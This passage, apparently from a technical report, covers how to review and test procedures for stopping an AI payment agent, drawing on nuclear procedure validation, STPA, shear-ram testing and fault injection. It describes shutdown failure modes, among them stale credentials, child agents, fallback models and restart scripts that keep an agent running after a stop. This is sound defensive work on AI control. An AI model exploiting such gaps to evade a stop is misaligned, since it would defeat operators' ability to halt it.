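An outside reviewer doesn't already know the procedure, so she can't fill in a missing step from memory as the author may. If this were the only advantage, an in-house engineer from an unrelated team, such as payroll, would do as well as an expensive firm. Even the author might do well enough after a few weeks away from the text.

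An independent reviewer may find more gaps because she has different expertise. Someone who has examined thirty payment systems will ask about retry intervals because she has seen them cause trouble. If expertise is the reason, the company should look for experience, and an excellent reviewer from its own staff might find more gaps than a mediocre outsider.

An independent reviewer may also have different incentives, because the gaps she finds don't create more work for her. If incentives are what matters, the company should change who appoints and pays reviewers.

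Finally, an independent reviewer may find more gaps because she spends more hours on the procedure. The people who wrote it might find just as many if their manager gave them two weeks with no other work.

The existing evidence mostly leaves several of these explanations open:

| Evidence | Who differed from whom | Explanations it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| NRC inspections | Inspectors from the staff who had checked the procedures earlier | All four |
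| Crystal River and Wolf Creek | An author from an operating crew, at different plants | Fresh eyes, expertise, and differences between the plants |
| UCS study | Internal auditors from workers and inspectors | Expertise, incentives and hours |
| DeepMind review | Outside reviewers from authors who did no equivalent second review | All four |
| Gujarat experiment | Outside auditors under two systems of payment and checking | Pay and the threat of a repeat measurement |

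Only the Gujarat pollution experiment used random assignment, and it provides the best evidence that incentives can change what a reviewer reports. But all its auditors were outsiders, so it doesn't show how well people review their own work. Its auditors also mainly had to report readings honestly, while someone checking a procedure has to notice that a step is missing.

Experience seems to help reviewers find problems, unless it makes them so familiar with the system that they overlook errors in the text. In the DeepMind review, experience helped people see problems early. The Crystal River inspectors recommended that the new checkers know the plant's design in general, but warned that licensed operators might be too expert to notice the discrepancies. An operator who knows which switch the text means may not notice that the text has its name wrong. Experience of checking documents doesn't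 have this drawback, because it teaches a person what to look for without filling in what the text leaves out. The invoice company might therefore do best with a reviewer who has examined many stop procedures but has never used the company's payment system, as long as someone is available to answer her questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test these explanations by having authors and outsiders check the same procedures for the same number of hours. They would have to know beforehand where the gaps were, and the simplest way to ensure that is to plant them, for instance by deleting the step that revokes a second key. But an author who remembers writing that step may notice that it is missing, which is easier than finding a real mistake.

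It would be better to plant traps in the system before anyone writes the procedure. The researchers could build a test version of a payment agent with traps such as a queue that retries after fifteen minutes, a key that no diagram shows, and a revocation page that only administrators can open. They would give the authors a slightly outdated description of the system, like one an employee might receive at a real company. An author who trusted the description would write the gaps into her own procedure. Everyone could discover the traps by examining the system's settings and records.

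Each procedure would then go to reviewers who worked separately from the same uncorrected version. Different pairs of reviewers would test different explanations:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The author at once, against another author who waits three weeks before checking her own text | Whether time away gives an author fresh eyes |
| The author, against a colleague who received the same description and has the same experience | The effect of having written the text |
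| That colleague, against a colleague who never saw the outdated description | The effect of sharing the author's false belief about the system |
| That second colleague, against an outsider with long experience of checking procedures, both on a fixed fee | Mainly the effect of expertise |
| The experienced outsider on a fixed fee, against an equally experienced one whom the author may or may not hire again | The effect of incentives |

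Everyone would have, say, eight hours, including the time outsiders need to learn how the system works, because a company would have to pay for that time too. The researchers should record when each person finds each gap. If the staff who wrote the procedure stop finding gaps after three hours while the outsiders are still finding them at hour eight, extra hours are worth more when outsiders work them. If both groups are still finding gaps at the same rate, the company may only need to give its own staff more time.

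Graders who didn't know who wrote each finding would rate its severity. The researchers would first need to rewrite the findings in a common style, since an insider's abbreviations would reveal who she was. The graders could use three levels, depending on whether the gap would make the stop fail, delay it, or only confuse or annoy the operator. The researchers could check the findings rated most severe by carrying out the faulty procedure on the test system to see whether payments continued.

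The graders should also count false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every line would catch every gap, but the company would spend weeks answering her objections.

The experiment would have to be large enough for the result to mean something. Call each chance that one reviewer has to find one gap a gap-review. Suppose that authors really catch 50 percent of the gaps and outsiders 65 percent. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and they accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none. A standard approximation for the number of gap-reviews in each group is

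*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two catch rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen 80 and 5 percent. With 0.50 and 0.65, this gives 167, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. If the outsiders caught only 55 percent, the more exact formula would require about 1,565 in each group. A modest advantage would therefore be expensive to detect, even though it could matter to a company whose agent can do a lot of damage.

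If each procedure had ten gaps, 170 gap-reviews would seem to need only 17 procedures. But gaps within a procedure are not independent. A confusing text makes all of its gaps harder to find, and a tired reviewer may miss several in a row. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of gaps in each procedure and *r* measures how much the results within one review resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. The effect is large even when *r* is small:

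| Resemblance within a review (*r*) | Gap-reviews needed in each group | Procedures with ten gaps each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 247 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 323 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 476 | 48 |

The researchers would need data from a small pilot to choose the right row. Giving both groups the same procedures would somewhat reduce the number of reviews needed, because a confusing text would then hinder both authors and outsiders. Testing several explanations at once would increase the number, because each comparison needs enough reviews of its own.

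With 33 procedures, one comparison between authors and outsiders would take 66 eight-hour reviews, or 528 hours. That is slightly less than the four person-months that six people spent on DeepMind's one document. The researchers would also have to build the test system and pay the procedure authors and the graders. The total would still be small for a large AI developer or a government institute.

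Volunteers on a test system wouldn't have a launch date or a manager waiting for their signature, so the experiment could understate how much incentives matter. A company could get more realistic data by having two teams swap procedures. Each author would spend four hours reviewing her own procedure and four reviewing the other team's. Half of the authors would start with their own. One company would seldom have enough procedures for a firm answer, but several could pool their results if they agreed beforehand on how to grade gaps.

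## Checking the procedure on paper

A reviewer can find many gaps in the invoice company's procedure before anyone touches the payment agent. She needs the text, read access to the system's settings, and a few hours with the people who would carry out the stop. This work takes little effort, and it keeps the company from wasting a night on a drill that ends after one minute because the first command doesn't exist.

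The reviewer should first check each step of the procedure against the system, then look for missing steps, and then discuss the procedure with the people who will use it. Otherwise, the night staff might spend an hour discussing a button that the engineers have already removed.

### Tracing each step to the system

Under one line of the procedure, the duty officer must pause all 40 sessions if she can't tell within two minutes how many suppliers a fault affects. The reviewer checks that the pause command exists in the version running today, that the duty officer's login can use it, and that it covers every server the sessions run on. She checks this in the system itself because the written description may be wrong. For the backup, she checks this week's rota and calls the shift engineer's number.

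Reviewers also need to check whether staff on shift could use each trigger. Suppose staff must act if the agent pays two invoices twice within ten minutes. At full speed, the agent sends 1,200 payments in that time. If no screen counts duplicates, the duty officer would have to spot two pairs among 1,200 rows by eye. The wording is precise enough for a reviewer to judge afterwards whether she should have acted, but nobody on shift could use it.

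For each step, the reviewer writes down where she found the answer and the date. If she can't trace a step, she leaves it open in her log instead of assuming it is correct.

American nuclear plants separate this comparison from the later work with operators. The NRC's 1982 guidelines, NUREG-0899, recommended that each plant set out its own rules for writing emergency procedures. In 1983 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, published guidelines for validating those procedures. The *Emergency Operating Procedure Validation Procedure* (1984) from Point Beach Nuclear Plant in Wisconsin describes a process based on these guidelines.

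The plant's checkers first verified the text's written correctness, such as legibility and consistent format, and its technical accuracy. The technical check included the symptoms operators use to decide when to start the procedure. The checkers gave separate verdicts on the wording and the technical content of every step, caution and note. They filled in 13 discrepancy sheets for one draft procedure.

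The two checks need different skills. An editor could notice that the invoice procedure calls the same button "pause" on page 1 and "suspend" on page 3, but only someone who can see the access settings would discover that the duty officer isn't allowed to press it.

### Looking for missing steps

Comparing the written steps with the system can't reveal missing steps. Engineers have several methods for finding them, and two of those methods give noticeably different results for the instruction "pause all 40 sessions".

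Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system or process one part at a time. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For the pause instruction, the first few entries might be:

| How the step fails | Effect | How staff would notice | What the procedure needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command returns an error | All 40 sessions keep paying | An error message | A second way to stop them, such as revoking the keys |
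| The command reaches only 38 sessions | Up to six payments a minute continue | The bank's record shows new payments | The check of the bank's record, which it already has |
| The duty officer pauses the test copy by mistake | The live agent keeps paying | Nothing on her screen, which reads "paused" | The live agent's exact name, and a payment count beside the button |

Many versions of FMEA also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. This can rank a serious failure below a minor one. For example, paying a whole month's invoices twice might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. The company should therefore look at severity separately before it uses the combined score.

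System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the idea that a system can cause harm even if all its parts work. The analyst decides which losses matter and which states of the system could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, she asks when it would be harmful to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, she works out what could cause each harmful case.

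| Question about the pause | A harmful case |
|---|---|
| What if nobody orders it? | The duty officer thinks the shift engineer is already dealing with the alarm |
| What if somebody orders it wrongly? | The "duplicates" are two instalments of the same invoice, and good payments stop |
| What if it comes too early, too late or out of order? | It reaches a session that has sent a payment but hasn't recorded it |
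| What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? | The scheduler automatically resumes paused sessions after an hour |

The FMEA of the same instruction missed the case of the unrecorded payment. The bank has the payment but the company's accounts still list the invoice as unpaid, as with an abrupt stop that revokes every key. A colleague paying urgent suppliers by hand finds the invoice on the list and pays it again.

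The stop was supposed to end duplicate payments, but it has caused another one. The command paused the session at once, the bank followed its instructions, and the colleague paid an invoice that the accounts showed as due. An analyst who looked only for ways the pause could fail would find nothing to record.

This would happen often. If each session spends 2 of every 20 seconds between sending a payment and recording it, a pause will catch four of the 40 sessions there on average. If the sessions run at full speed and independently of one another, the chance that it catches at least one is

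1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985

or about 98.5 percent. If engineers tested the pause once on a single session, however, they would have only a 10 percent chance of seeing the problem.

The company could change the software so that a session always records a payment before it pauses. It could also forbid manual payments until someone has compared the accounts with the bank's record. The second remedy works even if the software is faulty, but suppliers who need urgent payment would have to wait longer.

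A careful analyst could have found the same gap with FMEA if she had also examined the bookkeeping step and asked what would happen if an entry were missing. STPA makes the gap harder to overlook because she has to ask about timing for every control action. It also takes longer, so the company might use FMEA for the whole procedure and STPA only for the few actions that stop or restart payments.

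### STPA applied to stopping an AI agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. The paper reconstructs the developer's safeguards from documents published by real companies. One of the eight hazards it identifies is that the way the developer deploys the agent creates dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

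They derived three requirements from this hazard. They got the first by reversing the hazard, so the deployment must never create such dependencies. The second is that if it does, the company must detect the problem and restore its ability to roll back or shut down before the agent may continue any action that matters for safety. The third is that once the problem has caused losses, the company must stop or isolate the agent some other way, for example by shutting down its servers, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and redesign the system before using it again.

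Suppose the invoice company's salaries program starts using one of the payment agent's keys. Staff can then no longer revoke that key without stopping salary payments. The first requirement would have ruled out sharing the key. The second would require the payment agent to stop sending payments until each program had its own key. The company's procedure includes neither requirement, so the agent could run for months while staff are afraid to revoke the key.

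Carlucci and colleagues also asked when the command to end one running copy of the coding agent would be unsafe. It would be unsafe for an engineer not to use it when the agent no longer responds to chat messages, to use it only after the agent has refused several commands, or to use it while the agent is working normally. For this command, they left blank the question about stopping too soon or continuing too long, presumably because ending a program is a single action. A pause lasts for some time, so the invoice company has to answer that question too.

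They then used a language model to generate about 250 detailed scenarios that could lead to unsafe actions or make a correct command ineffective. After checking these, they had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general types. One closely resembles the unrecorded payment, in which a stop interrupts a task halfway and leaves the system in a corrupted state. In others, the agent keeps using a stored credential after staff have changed its permissions, or a program that must cooperate in its own shutdown doesn't respond. Some scenarios concern people, such as an employee who knows she should stop the agent but expects to suffer for it, or colleagues who become less willing to obey the next order after a false alarm.

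Researchers using a related method, which looks for gaps in published plans, found that the companies' published documents described a power to pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model without naming anyone who holds it. The documents did name an executive who could authorise a temporary internal deployment before a full audit was complete, but not one who could scale a deployment back. The researchers point out that such people may exist inside the companies.

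Nobody has tested these results at a real developer. The researchers had no operational data, so they didn't confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice or rank them by importance. They expect that other analysts working from the same documents would produce a different list. They rejected FMEA because it examines components one at a time, but they didn't run both methods and compare the findings. Their study shows that analysts can use STPA to write specific requirements for a shutdown, but it doesn't measure how many real gaps the method finds or misses.

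### Walking through the text with its users

Once the reviewer has corrected the obvious errors, she needs to find out whether the staff can use the procedure. In a table-top review, they explain what they would do as she describes a developing incident. In a walk-through, they go through the steps where they would perform them, but without operating the equipment. A simulator lets them carry out the steps and see how the system responds.

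Point Beach had a checklist of 28 questions for this stage. Twelve were about usability, meaning whether the procedure gave operators enough information in a form they could understand, and the plant considered a table-top adequate for all of them. The other 16 were about whether the procedure fitted the plant's behaviour, its equipment and the number of people on shift. Seven of these needed a walk-through, including whether operators could perform the actions in the order and time given, whether they could get the instrument readings the procedure required, and whether the document was too bulky to hold.

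At the invoice company, a table-top exercise might show that the duty officer doesn't know which suppliers are urgent. A walk-through at her desk could show that she has to close the payments screen to open the bank's record.

The plant also accepted a table-top as a test of whether the shift could carry out the steps. That seems optimistic, since at Crystal River only walk-throughs revealed that operators had trouble keeping their place.

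Two of the plant's rules are worth copying. It chose operators whose training was representative of everyone who would use the procedures, and it let the procedure's writer comment on proposed corrections but not approve them. If the invoice company sent its most experienced duty officer to the walk-through, it would be testing the procedure on the person least likely to get stuck.

Point Beach did not validate its own procedures on a simulator. An owners' group had already tested the generic guidelines behind them on another plant's simulator, and Point Beach thought this gave some assurance. The invoice company would take a similar shortcut if it relied on a software vendor's test of the pause command. That test would not cover the company's own keys, queue or staff.

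Operations Engineering, Inc.'s *Emergency Operating Procedure Validation Program Plan* (1986) set out 25 simulator scenarios for one ordinary shift of operators at Nine Mile Point 1, a nuclear plant in New York State. Five of the scenarios included talk-throughs for conditions the simulator couldn't reproduce. Evaluators would compare the operators' actions with a prepared outline and record every deviation, such as a skipped step, a wrong decision or a misread instruction. These records can reveal a confusing sentence in the procedure even when the operators recover and bring the plant under control.

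The planners worked backwards from the procedures, listing the ways operators might have to respond and inventing an accident that would lead to each one. This method is a good way to cover every major section of the procedures, but it can't produce an accident that they don't address. Operations Engineering partly made up for this by including events that had caused concern elsewhere in the industry. The invoice company could do the same by asking its bank how other customers' payment systems have failed.

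### A trial of assurance interviews

A reviewer can also interview users about how their organisation built and runs an AI system. Kim and colleagues developed a framework for such reviews and tried it out. The framework includes a chart of who is responsible for what, questions for each role, and a template for the report. Reviewers grade each stage of the system's life on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

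The researchers used the framework on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already taken out of service. They also interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing.

The interviews uncovered problems, but none of those the researchers describe concerned a shutdown. The firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and hadn't adequately consulted the employees who were supposed to use it. At the agency, a user wanted concrete information about the housing tool's effects but had no way to get it.

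Six experts also heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most considered it sound, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review.

The researchers acknowledge that this is early evidence. They developed the grading scale partly from the interviews at the firm, so that case was not an independent test of it. They did not examine either system's data, performance records or documentation, and they had no comparison group. A research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work.

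For someone reviewing a stop procedure, the trial's difficulties may be more useful than its successes. One user of the housing tool was unsure whether their answers had helped, because the questions were so far from how they usually thought. The reviewer at the invoice company should therefore ask the duty officer to show how she would stop the agent, rather than ask whether its oversight is adequate. Both organisations also lost knowledge when team members left, so the reviewer should interview the people who wrote the procedure soon after they finish.

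### The findings log

The reviewer needs a record that makes it hard for anyone to forget a finding. Point Beach used a separate sheet for each discrepancy, with spaces for the page and step, the proposed correction, the writer's comments, the superintendent's decision and the name of the person who changed the text. If the superintendent rejected a correction, the team had to propose another on a new sheet. Nine Mile Point's plan required a written justification whenever reviewers decided a discrepancy needed no correction.

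The reviewer's log for the invoice company might contain these six gaps:

| Gap | Severity | Evidence on paper | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The duty officer can't pause all sessions | Critical: she can't carry out the stop | Her role has permission only to view sessions | Ask her to pause the test copy with her own login |
| 2. Paused sessions resume after an hour | Critical: payments start again | The scheduler's default setting | Pause a test session and watch it for 70 minutes |
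| 3. A pause can leave a payment unrecorded | High: staff may pay the invoice twice | The code sends the payment before it updates the accounts | Pause 40 busy test sessions and compare the accounts with a simulated bank's record |
| 4. Staff watch for ten minutes, but a queue retries after fifteen | High: they may declare the agent stopped too early | The queue's retry setting | Put a failed payment in the test queue, stop the agent and watch for 20 minutes |
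| 5. The shift engineer's number is out of date | Medium: the stop is late if the duty officer doesn't answer | The staff directory has a different number | Page the backup at night and time the answer |
| 6. The text says "pause", but the button says "suspend" | Low: a moment's confusion | A picture of the screen | Ask a new duty officer to find the button |

The log keeps the evidence separate from the confirming test because a finding on paper can be wrong. For example, another setting may override the scheduler's default, and then paused sessions would stay paused. But the company shouldn't wait for a test before making an easy repair. It can correct the telephone number the same day and then test the new one.

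Gaps can also be more severe in combination. The wrong telephone number for the shift engineer would normally cause only a delay. But if the duty officer can't pause the sessions, only the shift engineer is left with the authority to order a stop under the procedure, and nobody can reach him. The reviewer should read the whole log again before she assigns the final ratings.

### What a paper review misses

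A reviewer can rarely tell from settings and documents how long a step will take. Suppose the scheduler pauses sessions one after another and needs three seconds for each. The last session would then pause after two minutes, during which the agent could have sent about 120 more payments. If the manual describes the command only as immediate, the reviewer would have to time it.

Walk-throughs don't fully solve this problem. Point Beach's checklist used them to judge whether operators could meet time limits, but the plant's instructions told the team to stop and discuss each discrepancy, so the total time doesn't show how long the procedure takes. The invoice company could do one walk-through with interruptions to find problems and a second without interruptions to get a rough time, though staff would still only be pretending to operate the system.

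A reviewer can also miss dependencies that nobody has written down. For example, an accountant may have made a small program that restarts the payment agent whenever the month-end figures look out of date. The program isn't in the procedure, the diagram or the scheduler's settings, so the reviewer has no reason to look for it. If the duty officer stopped the agent on the last day of the month, the program would start it again.

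Work also changes in ways that the written procedure doesn't show. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a developer's safeguards could weaken through a series of reasonable decisions. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, engineers remove monitoring rules that haven't caught anything, and the same number of reviewers has to check a growing share of the agent's work. The researchers inferred this pattern from documents and could not observe whether it happens. Similarly, a reviewer who only reads the invoice company's procedure can't observe whether people work the way its writers expect.

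Finally, a paper review reveals little about how people behave under stress. The duty officer may follow every step correctly on a quiet afternoon with the reviewer beside her. During a real incident, she might have two phones ringing, a finance director who wants the payments to continue, and an alarm that was false the last three times. The reviewer can ask the duty officer whether she would still pause all 40 sessions without anyone's permission, but she may not know.

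## Testing the stop on a running system

The reviewer can confirm most of the gaps in her log only by stopping the agent. For example, to learn whether paused sessions resume making payments after an hour, an engineer has to pause one and watch it for 70 minutes.

These tests measure what happens after somebody gives the stop command. An engineer can give it, because she only needs to know whether it works. The company has to test separately, with the night staff, how long people take to notice a problem and decide what to do.

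### The test sequence

The company should begin with the smallest stop, so that a fault shows up while it affects one session instead of 40. If a test fails, the engineers fix the fault and repeat the test before continuing. The limits below are for the invented invoice company, and other companies would need their own.

| Test | Measurement | Pass criterion | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
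| One session | Time from the command to the session's last payment | No payment after 5 seconds, while the other 39 sessions keep working | Let the session send only one-cent payments to the company's own second account |
| All 40 sessions | Time to the last payment from any session, and the number sent in the meantime | No payment after 30 seconds or during the next 70 minutes, and the accounts match the bank's record | Choose a quiet hour and pay urgent suppliers first |
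| One credential | Time until the bank refuses the key | The bank refuses it within 60 seconds, even from a session that is already open, and no other program fails | Have a replacement key ready |
| Every credential | Time to revoke all the keys, and time to replace them | The bank refuses every key within 5 minutes, including keys that the agent obtained with other keys | Use a test copy first, then agree on a time with the bank |
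| Loss of the normal control channel | Time to stop all sessions by another route | No payment after 5 minutes, without anyone using the scheduler's control page | Block the page for the tester only, so that a colleague can still use it |
| Loss of the scheduling software | What the sessions do without it | No payment after 60 seconds, and no other program restarts the sessions | Use a test copy, or a single server |
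| Full stop with restart | Time to reach the safe state, time to resume normal work, and the status of every payment | The safe state lasts 70 minutes, nothing restarts by itself, and the agent pays no invoice twice afterwards | Have two employees ready to pay suppliers by hand |

The times should come from the bank's record, because the scheduler's screen may show "paused" while a session is still paying. But the bank's record can miss a late stop if the test session pays too infrequently. A session normally pays once every 20 seconds, so one that took 15 seconds to stop would make a payment between the fifth and fifteenth seconds only half the time. The other half of the time, it would wrongly pass the five-second test. The engineer can avoid this by having the test session send a one-cent payment every second.

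When the engineer revokes one credential, she should leave a session open and try to pay from it afterwards, because some services check a key only when a session begins. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describes a scenario in which a customer-support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, which lets an attacker use account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. The test also shows whether anything else depends on the key. If the salaries program fails when the payment agent loses its key, the company has found a shared key that nobody listed. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew that each workload have its own identity. A company that does this can test revocation on one group of agents without affecting the others.

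Revoking every credential is harder to rehearse because somebody has to replace them all afterwards. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a checklist how long it would take to replace every credential and when staff last did it "for real rather than on paper". Slow replacement could also delay the stop itself, because staff who know they will need two days to issue new keys may hesitate to revoke the old ones.

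The control channel is whatever staff normally use to send commands, in this case a web page on the company's network. An incident serious enough to need a stop may also take down that network, so the company needs another route, such as a phone call asking the bank to suspend the keys, or a separate login that staff can use to cut the agent off from the model it runs on. The UK's NCSC advises organisations to keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service apart where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Staff can then cut the link between the agent and the model without shutting down anything else.

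If the scheduling software crashes, the sessions may carry on with their current lists of invoices, and the pause command will no longer reach them. A safer design gives each session permission to work for 60 seconds at a time, which it must renew with the scheduler. When the scheduler fails, the permissions run out and the sessions stop by themselves, though together they could still send up to 120 payments in that last minute. The engineers also need to watch for a backup scheduler that detects the crash and restarts everything.

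The full stop with restart is the only test that covers the whole procedure, including the telephone calls and the manual payments. The restart can also reveal faults that stopping alone would not. For example, a queue that stored messages during the stop may deliver them all when the agent restarts, including the ones that caused the problem.

### Establishing which mechanism stopped the system

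A system sometimes stops even though the mechanism meant to stop it has failed. This happened in February 1983 at Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey. Electric power holds the reactor's control rods in place. Opening either of two circuit breakers cuts that power, and the rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction.

According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic protection system used only one of them, while the operators' manual switch used both. On 22 February, with the reactor at 20 percent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the automatic system signalled the breakers to open, but neither did. About three seconds later, operators who had seen the level falling tripped the reactor by hand. This worked because the manual switch also used the other device.

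The plant's investigation concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor. Nobody realised that both breakers had failed, although the control-room indicators and computer data had shown it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The staff restarted the reactor. Three days later both breakers failed again, and this time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped it. The staff discovered the failure on the 22nd only after this second one.

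The NRC attributed the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance and fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine. The NRC later estimated that, with the breakers in that condition, the two events together had carried about a 0.5 percent chance of core damage. In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), the NRC required plants to confirm before restarting that they understood why the reactor had shut down and how the safety equipment had responded. It also required tests after maintenance, and it required many plants to change their breakers so that the automatic signal would use both devices.

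A shutdown test on an AI system must establish which mechanism stopped the activity, as well as whether it stopped. Suppose the invoice company's monitor sends an automatic pause, the duty officer revokes the keys three seconds later, and the payments stop. If the pause failed and only revoking the keys stopped the payments, everyone may still believe that both mechanisms work.

The engineers can test the pause and the key revocation separately by pausing the sessions while the keys are valid and revoking the keys while the sessions are running. After a real stop, they can check the bank's record for refused payments. If the bank refused 200 attempts after the duty officer revoked the keys, the sessions were still trying to pay, so the pause had not worked.

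### Testing under the heaviest load

Offshore drillers also depend on an emergency stop, called a blowout preventer, which is a stack of large valves on top of an oil well. As a last resort, two steel blades called shear rams cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. WEST Engineering Services' *Mini Shear Study* (2002), written for the US government, examined whether a rig's shear rams could cut its drill pipe under the most demanding conditions they might meet.

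WEST had information on 14 rigs. Seven had never tested their rams on pipe. The other seven had tested theirs at the surface, and five of those cut the pipe and sealed. WEST then added the extra pressure that the rams would need in deep water. It had enough data to do this for six of the rigs, and only three would still have passed. This shows that the surface test was too easy, but it can't give a failure rate for the industry, because it is a calculation for a small group of rigs that WEST happened to have worked with.

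The industry's standard test called for a lighter pipe than many of the newest rigs used, with no tension in the pipe and no pressure in the well. Manufacturers had also made drill pipe tougher over the years. In one comparison, a new pipe needed almost 2,000 pounds per square inch more pressure to cut than an old one with the same specifications, and workers could not tell the two generations apart by sight. A follow-up, WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004), found that the usual formula didn't consistently predict the greatest force a cut would need. It recommended new tests or checks whenever the pipe became stronger or changed size.

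Researchers carried out many more studies after the 2010 blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. But according to BSEE (2023), the US offshore safety regulator, none of these studies had yet tested or simulated the rams with oil and gas rushing through the well, as happens in a blowout.

For AI, the requirement is to test the stop under the heaviest load it may have to work against, and to repeat the test when that load grows. The load grows when a company adds sessions, switches to a faster model or connects the agent to more services.

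European trading firms already test at twice their recent peak, which would be 240 payments a minute for the invoice agent. Engineers could build a test copy in which each of the 40 sessions pays every 10 seconds, and connect it to a simulated bank that, like the real one, can process 150 payments a minute. At the agent's normal speed of 120 payments a minute, the bank's queue would stay empty. At 240, the queue would grow by 90 payments a minute and reach 900 after ten minutes.

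The engineer now pauses all 40 sessions, and we assume for simplicity that the pause takes effect at once. The scheduler's screen correctly shows that no session is sending payments, but the bank keeps making payments for another six minutes until it has cleared the 900 in its queue. A test at normal speed would have missed this. The same backlog could build up at the agent's normal speed if the real bank slowed to 30 payments a minute one evening, and the bank would then need half an hour to clear it.

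The company's own confirmation step would also miss the backlog. It requires that the bank's record show no *new* instruction for ten minutes, and the 900 instructions are old. The procedure's description of the safe state already requires the bank to be holding everything it hasn't settled, so the engineers would have to add a check for that.

### Looking for residual activity

Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest that a problem has ended while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. For every payment, the company would have to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The engineers can do this by making the totals agree:

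payments sent = paid + held + cancelled + rejected

In the test, the agent sent 2,400 payments in ten minutes. The simulated bank paid 1,500 of them before the pause. The engineer then told the bank to hold the rest. This took 12 seconds, during which the bank paid another 30. It held 870. These numbers add up to 2,400, so no payment is missing at the bank.

The company's accounts list only 2,392 payments. The pause caught eight sessions after they had sent a payment but before they had recorded it. At this speed, each session spends 2 of every 10 seconds between those two steps, so the expected number is eight. The test confirms a fault that the reviewer suspected from reading the code. The engineers now know which eight invoices a colleague might pay a second time.

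Totals help only with recorded payments. To find other residual activity, the engineers can put a harmless, marked item in every place where work might survive a stop. Then they stop the agent and watch for the marks.

| Where activity may continue | What to set up before the stop | Where to look afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | A one-cent payment that fails at first and is due for a retry after 15 minutes | The bank's record, for at least 20 minutes |
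| Scheduled tasks | A task that writes a line to a file an hour later | The file, after 70 minutes |
| Child agents | A long, harmless job that the agent hands to a second agent | The cloud provider's list of running programs |
| Cached credentials | An open session that has already used the key once | The bank's record, after another one-cent attempt |
| Copies at other providers | A marked copy at each provider the company uses | Each provider's usage record and bill |
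| Actions handed to outside systems | A one-cent payment that the bank has accepted but not settled | The payment's status at the bank |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may start secondary tasks and create child agents in ways that operators can't always see. They recommend comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running. If engineers do this just before and just after a stop, they can tell whether an unregistered agent was already running or appeared during the test.

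A copy at another provider may exist for a good reason. Suppose the invoice company has set up its agent to switch to a second company's model whenever the first is unavailable. An engineer cuts the link to the first model to stop the agent. The software treats this as a breakdown and switches to the second model, and the agent keeps paying invoices. The engineers who built this backup wanted a reliable service and probably never considered that it would treat a deliberate stop as a breakdown.

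The method also depends on someone thinking of the right places to put the marked items. Nobody would have thought of the accountant's small program that restarts the agent at the end of the month. The engineers might find it by listing every login that has started the agent in the past year and asking each owner why. They could also run one of the full stops on the last day of a month.

Gleb Tsipursky proposes a similar drill for internet providers in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless changes to make, including a message to a contractor and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Somebody then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Withdrawing permission halfway is a good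 idea because an agent between tasks has far less unfinished work to leave behind.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest behaves. They might cut a cable, slow a server or delay a message, and then try to stop the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a related practice, chaos testing, for AI agents, though they mention it only in passing and give no results.

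Suppose the invoice company's engineers let a pause command reach a session but block the session's confirmation. The scheduler receives no answer, so it sends the command again after five seconds. If the same command both pauses and resumes, the first one pauses the session and the second restarts it. Ordinary tests don't reveal this fault because every confirmation arrives. The programmer can fix it by creating one command that always pauses the session and another that always resumes it.

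The engineers should begin with faults that are likely to accompany a real emergency. An out-of-control agent may produce so many messages that the stop command has to wait in a queue. If the scheduler processes ten messages a second and 3,000 are waiting, a command at the back of the queue takes effect five minutes later. At its normal speed, the agent would make another 600 payments in that time. A separate channel for stop commands would remove the wait, and the engineers could check this by filling the ordinary channel and sending a pause command through the separate one.

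Testers can't try everything, because seven tests and five faults make 35 combinations, and pairs of faults add another 70. They might reasonably run the all-sessions test and the full stop with each fault on its own, and the other tests with only the most likely pair of faults.

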